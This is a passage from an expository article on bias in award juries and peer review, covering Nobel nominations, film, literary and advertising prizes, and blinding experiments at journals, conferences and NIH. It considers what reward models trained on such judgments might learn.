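Accepted candidates of the other gender have an average merit of 0.95, compared with 0.5 for those of the nominator's own gender. If the candidates are split equally between the genders, the average for everyone accepted is about 0.54. This is slightly better than the 0.5 from a pool of only the nominator's own gender, but choosing the same number of people purely on merit would give about 0.73.

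The simulation starts with 15 nominators, all men. New candidates of both genders arrive one at a time, with merit distributed equally between the genders, and they can later become nominators. Every ten steps, one candidate wins a prize, with a chance proportional to the number of nominations received. Men win at first because the original nominators favor them, but their share of the prizes falls as women become nominators.

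The share of men falls more slowly when recent laureates automatically become nominators, as they do for the real prize. Most of the early laureates are men, so they nominate more men, who then win more prizes and become nominators. Choosing younger nominators weakens the effect.

The model shows that this rule can prolong an early group's dominance, but it doesn't measure how much the rule actually did so. The real committees passed over Ingold despite 112 nominations, so nominations affect the prize less directly than the model assumes. The example also assumes that men reject nine in ten women, whereas men in the archive nominated women about 94% as often as expected from the shuffled network. That figure doesn't establish how biased men were against women, because the archive has no record of women whom nobody considered.

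### Professors and students in economics

The economics prize began in 1969, and its nominations remain closed. Nominations from the first eight years should be available by now, but Dolton and Tol (2026), in *The Process and Dynamics of the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics, 1969-2026*, report that their request for access went unanswered. Researchers studying this prize therefore rely on lists of plausible candidates.

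In *Nobel begets Nobel*, Tol (2022) combined past winners with highly cited economists and traced who had taught whom. Each candidate got one point for a professor who had already won, half a point for a professor's professor, and so on, with similar measures for students and fellow students. Candidates were more likely to win if their students or fellow students had already won. Students of laureates were less likely to win than other candidates.

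This last result is fragile because it appears only when the analysis also accounts for fellow students. Without them, the effect turns positive and is not statistically significant. In an earlier version, *Nobel students beget Nobel professors* (2022), having a laureate as a professor made no significant difference. Dolton and Tol, who used 374 candidates and many more variables, also found no effect of having a laureate adviser or of sharing an adviser with a laureate. Even a real negative effect wouldn't show that the committee penalized candidates for having a famous professor. If such a professor helps a student become prominent enough to make the list, the listed students of laureates may have slightly weaker work than the others.

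Professors whose students won first had an advantage in all three studies, although Dolton and Tol count only eight laureates who won after their students. The student's prize may draw attention to the professor's earlier work, in which case the advantage could reflect a fair reassessment. The student, who can nominate after winning, may also lobby for the professor. Co-authors of earlier laureates also did better, and Dolton and Tol suggest this may be because good economists choose each other as partners, or because of nepotism or mentoring.

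A candidate's chances may also depend on which fields have won recently. Assar Lindbeck, who chaired the economics committee for 15 years, wrote that it rotated the prize among fields. Dolton and Tol found that one year's winning field helped predict the next year's, but they had estimated the pattern partly from the awards it was supposed to predict. When they used only past awards, the relationship was no longer significant. Lindbeck's account is better evidence that an economist could lose because of what the committee had rewarded the year before.

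## What studies of film, literary and advertising juries show

Prizes for films, books and advertisements have even fewer outside checks than the Nobel Prizes in science. Researchers who study these juries have no independent measure of artistic quality, so they use substitutes, such as another jury's opinion of the same films or the size of the team behind an advertisement. The strength of their evidence about bias depends largely on how good the substitute is.

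### Different voters for the same films

Some film awards, such as the Oscars, are given by peers who make films, and others by critics. Gino Cattani, Simone Ferriani and Paul Allison compared the two using records of awards and nominations for actors, directors, screenwriters and others between 1992 and 2004. According to the American Sociological Association's *Study finds that social ties influence who wins certain Hollywood movie awards* (2014), peers favored people at the core of the industry's social network, who had many ties to others in film. Critics didn't favor them and may even have preferred people at the network's edges. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for other influences on awards.

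The critics' choices serve as the benchmark because, if people at the core did better work, critics should have favored them too. This assumes that critics and film-makers look for the same things. A cinematographer may notice technical skill that a reviewer misses, and that skill may be what brought someone to the core. Critics may also be biased toward outsiders. So the comparison shows that the two groups respond to different things, but not which group judges quality more accurately.

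Niklas Steffens and colleagues compared two groups of peers, the voters for the Oscars and for the BAFTAs, the main British film awards. Jacobs, in *And the Oscar Goes to … an American*, reports their figures for the lead acting awards from 1968 to 2015:

| | Americans | Britons |
|---|---|---|
| Oscar nominees | 67% | 19% |
| Oscar winners | 78% | 14% |
| BAFTA nominees | 53% | 31% |
| BAFTA winners | 46% | 42% |

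British actors made up a larger share of winners than of nominees at the BAFTAs, and a smaller share at the Oscars. Talent alone can't explain this, because an actor's talent doesn't depend on which academy is voting. But the two academies may not have considered exactly the same films. Their voters also work in their own country's film industry, so an American voter is more likely to have worked with an American nominee. Some of the apparent national favoritism may therefore come from personal acquaintance, as it may in the Nobel nominations.

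The film's setting also mattered. American actors were 21 times more likely to have won an Oscar for a film about American culture than for one about another culture, and British actors were 20 times more likely to have won a BAFTA for a film about British culture. These ratios probably overstate the voters' preference, since American actors presumably make most of their films about America. Still, the setting is the part of this preference that a model writing screenplays could exploit.

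Litina, Mavropoulos and Zanaj (2025), in *Leading Ladies, Lagging Ratings*, treat the jury as the better judge when juries and the public disagree about films made between 1998 and 2008. They compared films with men in the top three roles to films in which women had the first, the first two or all three. In a sample of about 5,000 films, audience ratings were lower when a woman had the first role and lower still when women had the first two. Awards were more likely in both cases, and most likely with two women. With women in all three roles, neither ratings nor awards differed significantly from those of films with men in all three.

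The estimates for awards were 0.253, 0.401 and 0.265 for one, two and three women. The paper calls the rise from 0.253 to 0.401 a near doubling of the probability, but the figures appear to be coefficients from a logit model. If so, having women in the top two roles raised the odds of an award by about 49% compared with having three men.

Litina and colleagues conclude that audiences, especially men, are biased against films led by women. Their best evidence is a comparison of directors and producers. Films with female directors got lower ratings than films with male directors, but films with female producers, whose gender viewers rarely know, got higher ones. This pattern is consistent with viewers rating films lower when they know a woman led them.

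The paper measures ratings mainly by the number of IMDb users who gave a film at least 8 out of 10. This measure is weak because a film that fewer people watch will tend to score lower even if its viewers like it just as much. Men cast about 5.5 votes for every vote by a woman, and men's share of the votes fell as the number of women in leading roles rose. The paper lists the numbers of male and female voters among its control variables, but a count of high ratings is still a poor guide to what a typical viewer thought.

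Litina and colleagues use awards to measure quality, which is also open to question. If juries wanted to encourage films with prominent women, awards and ratings could differ even with an unbiased audience. A reward model trained on these ratings could learn to favor male leads, and one trained on the awards could learn to favor female leads. Averaging the two might remove the preference, but it wouldn't show which judgments were biased.

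Developers can sometimes trace bias to particular raters. Aguiar (2024), cited by Litina and colleagues, used a change in Rotten Tomatoes' rating system to study low scores for female-led films. A small group of online reviewers seemed to account for the bias. Here, checking who is allowed to vote would help more than collecting more votes.

### Minutes of a Dutch literary jury

Jury minutes are rarer evidence than award results, but they show what jurors discussed. *First impressions* (Oerlemans, 2026), a doctoral thesis on five Dutch prizes for first books, analyzed the unedited minutes of the jury for the ANV Debutantenprijs. It sorted the jurors' evaluative statements by subject, using a coding scheme that other researchers had developed for newspaper reviews. In the minutes from 2016 to 2019, jurors discussed the text, but also their own emotions, commercial considerations, other literary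 prizes and the author.

myScience's *Author background influences literary debut prizes* describes the jurors' romantic idea of a real author as someone who can spend all day toiling in an attic for the sake of art. They took authors with another career less seriously. When jurors considered a book too weak for the shortlist, they brought up the author's profession or background more often than they did with authors who seemed to write full time. Few Dutch authors can live from writing alone, so this attitude could put most newcomers at a disadvantage.

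The minutes show that jurors discussed authors as well as books, but not that anyone lost a place on the shortlist because of it. A juror who already disliked a novel might mention the author's job to explain its faults. Novels written around a full-time job might also be weaker on average, but the only measure of quality is the jury's own decision, which may itself be biased. Bias can also go unrecorded, because a juror put off by an author's career may talk only about style.

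Oerlemans found that the juries also favored clearly written novels with psychological depth and a clear structure, and that experimental books were less likely to succeed. Professional critics and ordinary readers used largely the same criteria, so adding them to the pool of raters would be unlikely to correct any bias against experimental writing. The preference for clear writing may not be a bias, since some people think a good novel should be clear.

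### Poets who judge each other

Literary juries often include former winners, who may judge the people who once judged them. For *On Poets and Prizes*, Spahr and Young listed the winners and judges of 40 American literary prizes worth at least $10,000, starting in 1918. The poetry prizes went to 429 poets, 41% of whom also served as judges, typically about six times. More than half of the winners had a degree from one of eight universities, and about 60% of the poets who judged had attended one of the eight.

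Many poets gave prizes to people who had given prizes to them or who later did so. Frank Bidart was a judge when Louise Glück won a Pulitzer Prize, and Glück was a judge when Bidart won the Wallace Stevens Award. When Glück won the Wallace Stevens Award, the judges included Lyn Hejinian, Ellen Bryant Voigt, Sharon Olds and Gerald Stern, all of whom had received prizes from committees that included Glück.

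Spahr and Young, who are poets themselves, don't accuse anyone of fraud. They point out that committees usually have several other members, that outsiders can't tell what role each one played, and that some judges may have stepped aside when a friend was a candidate. Two established poets can also sincerely admire each other's work. If a few excellent poets won most of the prizes and sat on most of the committees, they would often reward each other even without favoritism.

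Spahr and Young identify nine poets with links to all five of the leading awards they examine, and their figures give no sign that the nine favored each other. The nine won 78 prizes, and committees that included another of the nine awarded 24 of these, or 31%. But the nine helped award almost half of all the poetry prizes from 1948 to 2015, so if they had treated each other like everyone else, one might expect them to have judged nearly half of the group's own prizes too. The comparison is crude, since some of them won prizes before the others began judging.

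The figures do show how much influence a few people had. A reward model trained on these prizes would largely learn those people's taste, and adding more prizes with the same judges wouldn't change that.

Greater diversity among the winners did not necessarily widen the network. Poets who identified as other than white received 3% of the prizes in the twentieth century, but writers who did so made up 72% of winners in the latest five years Spahr and Young studied. Yet half of the fellows in one prestigious program for young poets had attended one of five universities.

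Hiding names may not help much in such a small field. When Spahr and Young judged anonymous manuscripts, they recognized many of the writers from work they already knew.

### Ties, favors and cliques in advertising

The poetry data don't include the poets whom committees considered and rejected, but the Silver Tag, a Norwegian contest for digital advertising, kept records of every entry. *Friends, Cliques and Gifts* (Aadland, Cattani and Ferriani, 2019) studied 902 entries by 1,734 people from May 2003 to April 2010. Each month, a jury of advertising professionals could choose a winner and give honorable mentions. Jurors couldn't take part in decisions about their own projects or those of colleagues at their firm, but they were allowed to judge the work of past collaborators.

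Aadland and colleagues measured how close each team was to the jury in three ways. Direct ties are the number of jurors who had worked with a team member in the previous two years. Reciprocity is the number of jurors who had received a win or a mention in those two years while a team member was on the jury. Cliquishness reflects the extent to which jurors and team members belonged to the same close group, in which any two people had worked together or shared a collaborator within the group.

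After controlling for the team's status and experience, the number of competing entries and a stand-in for quality, they found the following:

| | Chance of at least a mention | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ties | Higher | No significant difference |
| Reciprocity | Higher | Higher |
| Cliquishness | Higher | Lower |

Each additional juror with a direct tie raised the odds of at least a mention by about 28%. Each additional juror whom a team member had helped reward raised the odds of winning by about 21%. Some other estimates are too extreme to take literally. One juror whom a team member had helped reward appears to multiply the odds of at least a mention by about 1,200, and one unit of cliquishness appears to divide the odds of winning by more than 30,000. Such estimates usually arise when nearly all the entries with some feature had the same result, so their direction is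 more believable than their size.

Closeness to jurors helped a team get a mention but not a win. Aadland and colleagues suggest this is because jurors like the work of people close to them but don't want to look biased. The winner got a photograph and an interview in the contest's press release, while the mentions got a brief line at the bottom, so a juror could help a friend get a mention without attracting much attention. One former juror said in an interview that supporting past collaborators could cause big trouble, so jurors usually kept quiet or praised other projects.

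The film director Quentin Tarantino led the 2010 Venice Film Festival jury, which gave prizes to his former partner, an old friend and a mentor. He later recalled hearing that "a friend on the jury is your worst enemy" because the friend would be too embarrassed to give you a prize.

The evidence that direct ties have a weaker effect on winning than on getting a mention is weak. The two effects did not differ significantly in a statistical test, and Aadland and colleagues estimated them separately for theoretical reasons. Fewer entries win than get a mention, which also makes an effect on winning harder to detect. The contrast is much clearer for cliques, where the effect changes direction between mentions and wins.

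The stand-in for quality combined team size, the number of specialist agencies involved, such as animation or film companies, and whether more than one firm took part. These reflect a project's budget more than its creativity. Jurors had about ten times as many awards as other entrants and had probably worked with other talented people, so their former collaborators' entries may have been better in ways that the measure missed. The evidence for reciprocity has the same problem, since only a team with a former juror on it could benefit.

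The result for cliques is harder to explain by talent, because more talented teams should have received more wins as well as more mentions. However, a close group might produce competent, familiar work that deserves a mention but rarely a win. Some of the 19 interviews support this possibility. One interviewee described winning ideas as formulaic and said jurors found unfamiliar ideas hard to discuss. An account manager said jurors would choose a team they knew over an equally good one, partly because people who know each other agree about what matters.

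What a reward model learned from this contest would depend on how the developer paired the entries for training. If the clique's entries had a recognizable style, the model would learn to favor that style from pairs of mentions and entries that got nothing, but to avoid it from pairs of winners and mentions.

### Public and private votes

If jurors hold back because other people are watching, they should vote differently in private. Aadland, Cattani and colleagues (2020) investigated this in *Reflecting glory or deflecting stigma*, using the Silver Tag records and a series of online experiments.

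In the records, ties to jurors mattered most for teams without status. The researchers measured status by how central a team's members were in the industry's network. On a scale where a mention counts as 1 and a win as 2, high status raised the predicted score from 0.17 to 0.46 for teams with no ties to jurors, but lowered it from 1.64 to 0.49 for teams with ties to five. No team had more than five ties, and teams with many ties usually had high status, so the 1.64 figure is probably based on very few entries.

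The experiments solve the problem of unmeasured quality, because everyone judged the same 55-second commercial. In one of them, 509 Americans imagined that they were on a jury whose members would see each other's votes. They read that the commercial's creators were either well-known experts or non-experts, and either past collaborators of theirs or strangers. They then rated their willingness to give it an award from 1 to 7. The averages were:

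| | Well-known experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Past collaborators | 4.37 | 4.81 |
| Strangers | 4.61 | 4.31 |

High status helped creators with jurors who didn't know them but hurt them with jurors who had worked with them. Aadland and colleagues consider two explanations. Jurors who know the creators may need reputation less as a clue to quality, or they may worry that rewarding a famous acquaintance will look self-serving. Only this worry should depend on whether other jurors see the vote.

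In one experiment, 397 British participants were told they had worked with the creators before, and that the other jurors either would or would not see their votes. With public votes, well-known experts averaged 4.25 and non-experts 4.58. With private votes, the averages were 4.42 and 4.44.

These results fit the idea that jurors were worried about appearances, but only weakly support it. The gap under public voting was barely significant (p = 0.047), and it did not differ significantly between public and private voting. Participants were also ordinary people imagining a contest, with no professional reputation to lose.

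NYU Stern's *And The Winner Is… Dependent On Judging Accountability*, a summary from one of the researchers' universities, goes further, saying that high status and closeness to the jury significantly affect a candidate's chances of winning only when deliberations are private. The experiment didn't show this. Status made almost no difference in private, and the experiment couldn't test whether closeness helps more in private because all the participants had supposedly worked with the creators. In the Silver Tag, jurors knew how the others had voted, and both status and ties still helped.

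The experiment suggests that, for anonymous raters, privacy may remove a penalty against famous acquaintances rather than create a bonus for them. It gives no reason to expect privacy to remove favoritism in general. Oscar voters cast private ballots, but film-makers' awards still favored people at the core of the industry.

Raters who know whose work they are judging, as prize jurors usually do, may show a larger, smaller or even reversed bias when others can see their votes. A developer who combines verdicts from different juries should therefore record which votes were public.

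## Experiments that hide or change the author's name

Experimenters can separate the effect of an author's reputation from the effect of the work's quality by choosing at random which reviewers see the author's name. With enough reviewers, each group will have about the same mix of strict and lenient reviewers, and of specialists and outsiders. If the groups then judge the same paper differently by more than chance would explain, the name must be the reason. Researchers can't separate the two effects using prize archives and jury records, because good work helps build a reputation.

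Comparisons without random assignment can easily mislead. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* compares 56 computer systems conferences, some single-blind and some double-blind. If reviewers favor famous authors, the single-blind conferences should publish more of them. Measured by publication count, they did. The most prolific author of each paper averaged 272 publications at single-blind conferences and 231 at double-blind ones. But the h-index, which combines output with citations, was higher at the double-blind conferences (35.8 compared with 33.4). Both differences were statistically significant, but because authors choose where to submit, they are weak evidence about how reviewers behave.

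An experiment that changes authors' names needs a comparison group to show bias. In a 1982 study, Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published psychology papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and obscure affiliations. According to Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin's *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017), the journals recognized three and rejected eight of the other nine. Huber and colleagues point out that this could happen without any bias. If acceptance is partly random, many published papers would be rejected on resubmission even under their original names. When the machine learning conference NIPS put some papers through two parallel reviews, the results implied that a repeat selection would accept only 38–64% of the same papers.

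Later experimenters used two main designs. Some send one paper to many reviewers and randomly vary the author's name, which also works with AI judges. Others take real submissions and randomly hide the names from some reviewers. The second design doesn't randomize fame, so researchers check whether famous authors do better relative to other authors when reviewers can see the names than when they can't.

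### Two journal experiments

Rebecca Blank ran the classic experiment on hiding authors' names at the *American Economic Review*, which randomly assigned 1,498 papers to single-blind or double-blind review between 1987 and 1989. *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing* (Blank, 1991) reports that referees who didn't see the author's name were more critical and that the journal accepted fewer of the papers they reviewed. The difference between the two systems was about the same for women as for men.

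The results don't look much like simple status bias, though. Authors at top-ranked universities did about equally well whether or not referees could see their names, as did those at colleges and low-ranked universities. Authors from mid-tier institutions, from abroad or from outside academia did better when their names were visible. Referees may have recognized work from the top departments even without names, but that wouldn't explain why authors from abroad or outside academia benefited from being named.

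Even so, the finding that names affected decisions at all seems to have persuaded the journal to adopt double-blind review. Laband, in *Does the 'blindness' of peer review influence manuscript selection efficiency?*, quotes Orley Ashenfelter of the journal to that effect. The American Economic Association announced in 2011 that it would abandon double-blind review because anonymity was hard to maintain and deprived reviewers of information, such as authors' conflicts of interest.

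Kanu Okike and colleagues used the first design at an orthopedics journal. They told potential reviewers about a study in the coming year, let them opt out, and fabricated a paper about training to improve communication in the operating room. Half the copies named two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as the authors, and the other half named no one. The journal invited 256 reviewers, and 119 completed a review. According to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016), 87% of the reviewers who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who didn't. Reviewers who saw the names also rated the methods higher.

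Okike and colleagues planted five subtle errors in the paper, and reviewers who saw the famous names found about as many as those who didn't. So the names don't seem to have made reviewers read less carefully. Reviewers who saw them may have given the errors less weight, or trusted the authors to fix them. A test with five errors and 119 people could miss a small difference, but the result suggests that, as a training label, a list of specific errors may be less affected by reputation than an overall recommendation.

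### Two sets of reviewers for each paper

Tomkins and colleagues ran their experiment at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split 242 reviewers into two equal groups and let only one group see the authors' names and affiliations. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, although 47 received three reviews instead of four.

Tomkins and colleagues used the double-blind reviewers' ratings to measure quality. They then estimated how much more likely single-blind reviewers were to recommend a paper by a prominent author than another paper with the same double-blind rating. They counted authors as famous if they had at least 100 publications and three earlier papers at the conference. The top universities were the 50 highest-ranked in computer science, and the top companies were Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! and Facebook.

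| Feature of the paper | Odds of a positive review multiplied by | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Famous author | 1.63 | 1.05–2.53 |
| Top university | 1.58 | 1.09–2.29 |
| Top company | 2.10 | 1.31–3.35 |
| Same country as the reviewer | 1.15 | 0.71–1.86 |
| At least one female author | 0.78 | 0.55–1.11 |

If a reviewer has a 30% chance of recommending a paper by unknown authors, these multipliers raise the chance to about 41% for a famous author and 47% for an author at a top company. The three significant effects are each as large as the effect of raising the blind quality rating by 0.57 to 0.92 standard deviations.

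Unlike the Nobel nominators, reviewers showed no clear preference for authors from their own country, but the interval is wide enough to include a moderate preference. The result for women also wasn't significant on its own, but it became significant when Tomkins and colleagues combined it with results from other experiments.

Authors' names also influenced who reviewed which papers. Reviewers at this conference bid for the papers they want, and those who could see the authors' names bid for fewer papers (19.9 on average, compared with 24.9 for those who couldn't) and favored papers from top universities and companies. Someone who bids for a paper because of its author may already like that author's work.

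Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, show that this bidding could make reviewers look biased when they aren't. They also criticize the use of two blind reviewers' ratings to measure a paper's quality. Those ratings are noisy, so if famous authors do write better papers, some of the difference won't appear in them, and the analysis will attribute it to the name. In some of their simulations without any bias, the test found bias more than half the time, although it should have done so at most 5% of the time.

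A rough calculation suggests that noise in the blind reviewers' ratings probably explains only part of the estimated effect for famous authors. Ratings of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, which means that about 45% of the variation in the average of two ratings is noise. For that noise alone to produce the estimate, famous authors' papers would have to be about one standard deviation better than other people's, which would put their average paper above roughly 84% of the rest. That gap is possible, but it's large. Stelmakh and colleagues don't claim that the bias is absent.

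### A Nobel laureate and a novice

Huber and colleagues avoided the problem of measuring quality by using a single paper. Its real authors were Vernon Smith, who won the economics prize in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher who had 42. Both worked at Chapman University, so the affiliation was the same whichever name reviewers saw. The experimenters always labeled the name they showed as the "corresponding author," which doesn't rule out co-authors.

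The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. Each invitation named Smith, Inoua or no author. Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, the famous author, compared with 30.7% when it named no author and 28.5% when it named Inoua.

This complicates the main comparison, because people who agree to review a laureate's paper may differ from those who agree to review a novice's. Huber and colleagues solved this problem by sending three groups the same anonymous invitation and revealing the name, if any, only on the manuscript. These groups, shown in the first three rows of the table, wrote 313 of the 534 reports.

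| Name in the invitation | Name on the paper | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| None | Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| Inoua | Inoua | 114 | 52% | 30% | 15% | 4% |
| Smith | Smith | 107 | 19% | 30% | 36% | 15% |

The rejection rate was about 43 percentage points higher under Inoua's name than under Smith's. Without the no-name group, we couldn't tell how much of this gap was a bonus for the laureate and how much was a penalty for the novice. Comparison with that group gives a bonus of about 26 points and a penalty of about 17, both statistically significant. The no-name group shows what reviewers recommend when they have only the text, although it is an imperfect baseline because they may still imagine an author.

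The two experiments that each used a single paper found effects of similar size, measured in odds. Smith's name roughly tripled the odds that a reviewer would not recommend rejection, and the surgeons' names roughly tripled the odds that a reviewer would recommend acceptance.

Smith's name also improved the answers to all six of the journal's specific questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises the ratings of particular qualities. A developer who replaced an overall score with separate ratings for novelty, evidence and presentation would therefore not remove status bias. Author names had less effect on whether reviewers caught the planted errors in the orthopedics paper, perhaps because a reviewer either notices an error or doesn't.

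The last two rows of the table are closer to ordinary single-blind review, in which reviewers may know the author before they agree to take part. Reviewers who had accepted an invitation naming Inoua recommended rejection 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who first saw the name on the manuscript. The 52% is not significantly different from the 48% for the anonymous paper, though the sample was too small to detect a modest penalty. Smith's advantage remained. Scores from ordinary single-blind review may therefore contain a large bonus for famous authors and a much smaller penalty for unknown ones.

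Because hundreds of reviewers judged the same paper, the estimate is fairly precise for that paper, but one paper can't show how much the effect varies across papers. Reviewers who saw no name were almost evenly divided over whether to reject it, so a name had a lot of room to change the rejection rate. If only 5% of blind reviewers would reject a paper, a famous name can lower its rejection rate by at most 5 percentage points. This paper also proposed a theoretical model of speculation, and reputation might matter less for papers whose results reviewers can check directly.

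The gap in fame between the two authors was also extreme, and Huber and colleagues note that racial bias may have contributed, since Inoua is dark-skinned and Smith is light-skinned. The WSDM experiment has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, with hundreds of papers but few reviewers for each. Its smaller effects are probably a better guide to the advantage of an ordinary well-known researcher.

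### Experiments that found little bias

An institution's name seems to matter less than a laureate's name. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six fields to rate an abstract from their own field. They randomly varied whether the author worked at a prestigious American university, a less prestigious American university, or a less prestigious university outside the United States.

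The average ratings were almost identical. On a scale with a range of 16 points, the 99% confidence intervals ruled out differences larger than about 0.28 points. Only 2 of 36 comparisons within fields were statistically significant, about as many as expected by chance, and one of those two favored the less prestigious university.

This is strong evidence that affiliations had little effect in this survey, but the raters had nothing at stake. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could be larger when real decisions depend on the ratings. They also cite a study of 13,000 abstracts submitted to the American Heart Association's annual meetings, in which single-blind review favored American authors, especially those at prestigious American institutions, more than double-blind review did. *The present and future of peer review* concludes that such biases are highly sensitive to context,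 which fits these results. A developer therefore can't assume that a correction measured in one setting will work for scores from another.

### What happened when institutions hid names

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, switched to double-blind review in 2018. Sun, Barry Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, studied 5,027 papers submitted before and after the switch, using authors' past citations as a measure of prestige. They first tested whether the link between prestige and scores weakened after the switch, and found no significant change (p = 0.68).

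They then divided the papers into thirds by prestige. After the switch, scores fell significantly for the top third but did not change significantly for the other two. Between 2018 and 2019, when review was double-blind in both years, scores did not change significantly for any third. The researchers' own summary, *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (Information Matters, 2022), suggests that reviewers favor famous authors and treat everyone else as more or less anonymous.

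That would fit the results for Smith and Inoua, but the evidence is weaker. A significant fall in one group and no significant change in the others don't show that the groups changed by different amounts. Nobody randomly assigned papers to years, so other changes at the conference may also have contributed.

The switch didn't significantly change which groups got their papers accepted, probably because many papers in the top third were good enough without the premium. A reward model trained on acceptance decisions might therefore learn less of this bias than one trained on the scores.

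Reviewers also disagreed with each other more after the switch. A visible name gives them a shared cue, which can bring their scores closer together without making them more accurate. Developers often treat agreement between raters as a sign of good data, but some of the agreement before the switch may have come from the bias.

Sun and colleagues found some evidence that blind reviewers made better decisions. Papers rejected in 2018 gathered fewer citations over two years than papers rejected in 2017, as expected if reviewers rejected fewer good papers. But blind reviewers may also have been harsher on novel work, which can take longer to attract citations.

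In 2020, ICLR replaced its 10-point scale with four possible scores, and the link between authors' prestige and acceptance weakened. Sun and colleagues suggest that a coarser scale leaves less room to express a slight preference for reputable authors. However, ICLR had already hidden the names by then. Some of the remaining link may have reflected real differences in quality, and a coarser scale could have blurred those too.

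The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tested redaction on grant applications because Black scientists were much less likely than white scientists to receive funding. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) used 400 applications from Black scientists, 400 from white scientists matched to these on earlier scores and other characteristics, and 400 randomly chosen from white scientists. The plan was for three reviewers to read the original of each application and three others to read a version without names and institutions. Reviewers completed 7,155 reviews. On the NIH scale, 1 is the best score and 9 is the worst.

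| Applicants | Original version | Redacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| White, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| White, randomly chosen | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Redaction roughly halved the gap, but only by worsening white applicants' scores. The planned test of whether redaction affected Black applicants and matched white applicants differently wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.17), but a secondary test with the randomly chosen group was.

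Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations. Redaction may have removed a halo effect that favors well-known scientists and institutions and tends to benefit white applicants. Or it may have weakened the applications, because a leading expert in a technique could have relied on their name instead of describing the method in detail. If so, the effect would fade once applicants knew that reviewers wouldn't see their names.

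The results give little sign that reviewers were reacting to race itself. Redaction reduced the share of reviews that identified a Black applicant as Black from 58% to 28%, yet these applicants' scores barely changed. Another NIH-funded experiment put names that suggested a Black or white applicant on the same applications and found "little to no race or gender bias." But *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* objects that the experimenters didn't systematically check whether reviewers had guessed the purpose. A similar objection applies to the redaction study, because its reviewers knew it was about anonymity. They also never met to discuss the applications, as a real NIH panel does.

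*Blinded versus unblinded review* (UKSG, 2025) describes a large field study, led by Tim Pleskac, in which blinding had a more complicated effect on fairness than many people expect.

### How often reviewers guess the author

Hiding a name helps only if reviewers don't work it out. In the NIH experiment, reviewers correctly named the applicant or research group in about 22% of redacted reviews, guessed wrongly in 6% and made no guess in the rest. Leaving out the reviews with correct guesses hardly changed the results.

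Computer scientists seem to recognize authors about as often. Shah (2023), in *The role of author identities in peer review*, analyzed 451 reviews from ITCS 2023, a conference on theoretical computer science. In 56% of cases the reviewers had no idea who the authors were, in 19% they had a reasonable guess, and in 24% they knew. Shah also cites a study of three other conferences, where 70–86% of reviews contained no guess. When reviewers did guess, they named at least one author correctly 72–85% of the time. Some reviewers who didn't write down a guess may still have had one in mind.

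Many reviewers can find out online who wrote an anonymized paper. More than a third of reviewers at two leading conferences searched online for a paper they were reviewing. At the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2019, authors had posted just over half of the submissions on a public server, and 21% of the posted papers had at least one reviewer who had seen them.

If a quarter of reviewers know the author and react as they would in single-blind review, blinding removes about three quarters of the average bias. A half-point bonus for a famous name would shrink to about an eighth of a point. The remaining bias may be larger for the most prominent authors, whose work is probably the easiest to recognize. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that identified authors from their papers with 40–50% accuracy, rising to 80% for authors with at least 100 earlier publications.

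At ITCS 2023, reviewers saw the authors' names only after submitting a review and could then revise it. They changed the overall score in just 7.1% of reviews, and the changes had almost no correlation with the rank of the authors' institutions (0.019). Reviewers knew that Shah would analyze their changes, which may have made them reluctant to raise a score for a famous author. Still, the procedure gives developers a blind score to train on and a second score that shows how much seeing the name changed the reviewer's rating.

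## Whether an author's standing predicts quality

Seeing a famous name can make reviewers' judgments more accurate if the name provides evidence of the paper's quality that the text doesn't. *No Peeking*, a philosophical paper on peer review, defines blinding as removing "task-irrelevant information", but whether an author's name is irrelevant is partly an empirical question. Researchers can test this by having some reviewers score papers with the names visible and others score the same papers without them, then checking several years later whose scores better predicted what became of the papers. If reviewers use names as evidence, as Heesen's editor does, those who see the names should predict better.

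Two recent field experiments can test whether an author's standing predicts a paper's quality, because each covers hundreds of papers. Experiments in which hundreds of reviewers judge the same paper can't, because they provide only one paper's later history.

### A test at a neuroscience conference

Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, ran such a test on submissions to the 2020 meeting of Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. She randomly chose which of the 245 reviewers would see authors' names, then assigned each of the 657 submissions to two reviewers who saw them and two who didn't. Reviewers read a title, a 300-word description and a two-page summary, but not the full paper, and gave a single score from 1 to 10. Five years later, Uchida looked up each submission's citations and whether it had appeared in a journal.

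The table shows average scores by the status of the applicant, the author who would present the work.

| Applicant | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Not a student | 6.26 | 5.92 |
| Student | 5.73 | 5.74 |
| Top-20 university | 6.41 | 6.12 |
| Lower-ranked university | 5.62 | 5.59 |

Hiding names reduced the gap between students and others by about 66%, from 0.53 points to 0.18, and the gap between universities by about 32%, from 0.79 to 0.54. Nearly all of the change came from lower scores for the favored groups, as it did when ICLR hid names. Neither reduction is significant at the 5% level after adjusting for the number of comparisons (p = 0.07 for students and p = 0.18 for universities). Hiding names had no significant effect on differences between men and women.

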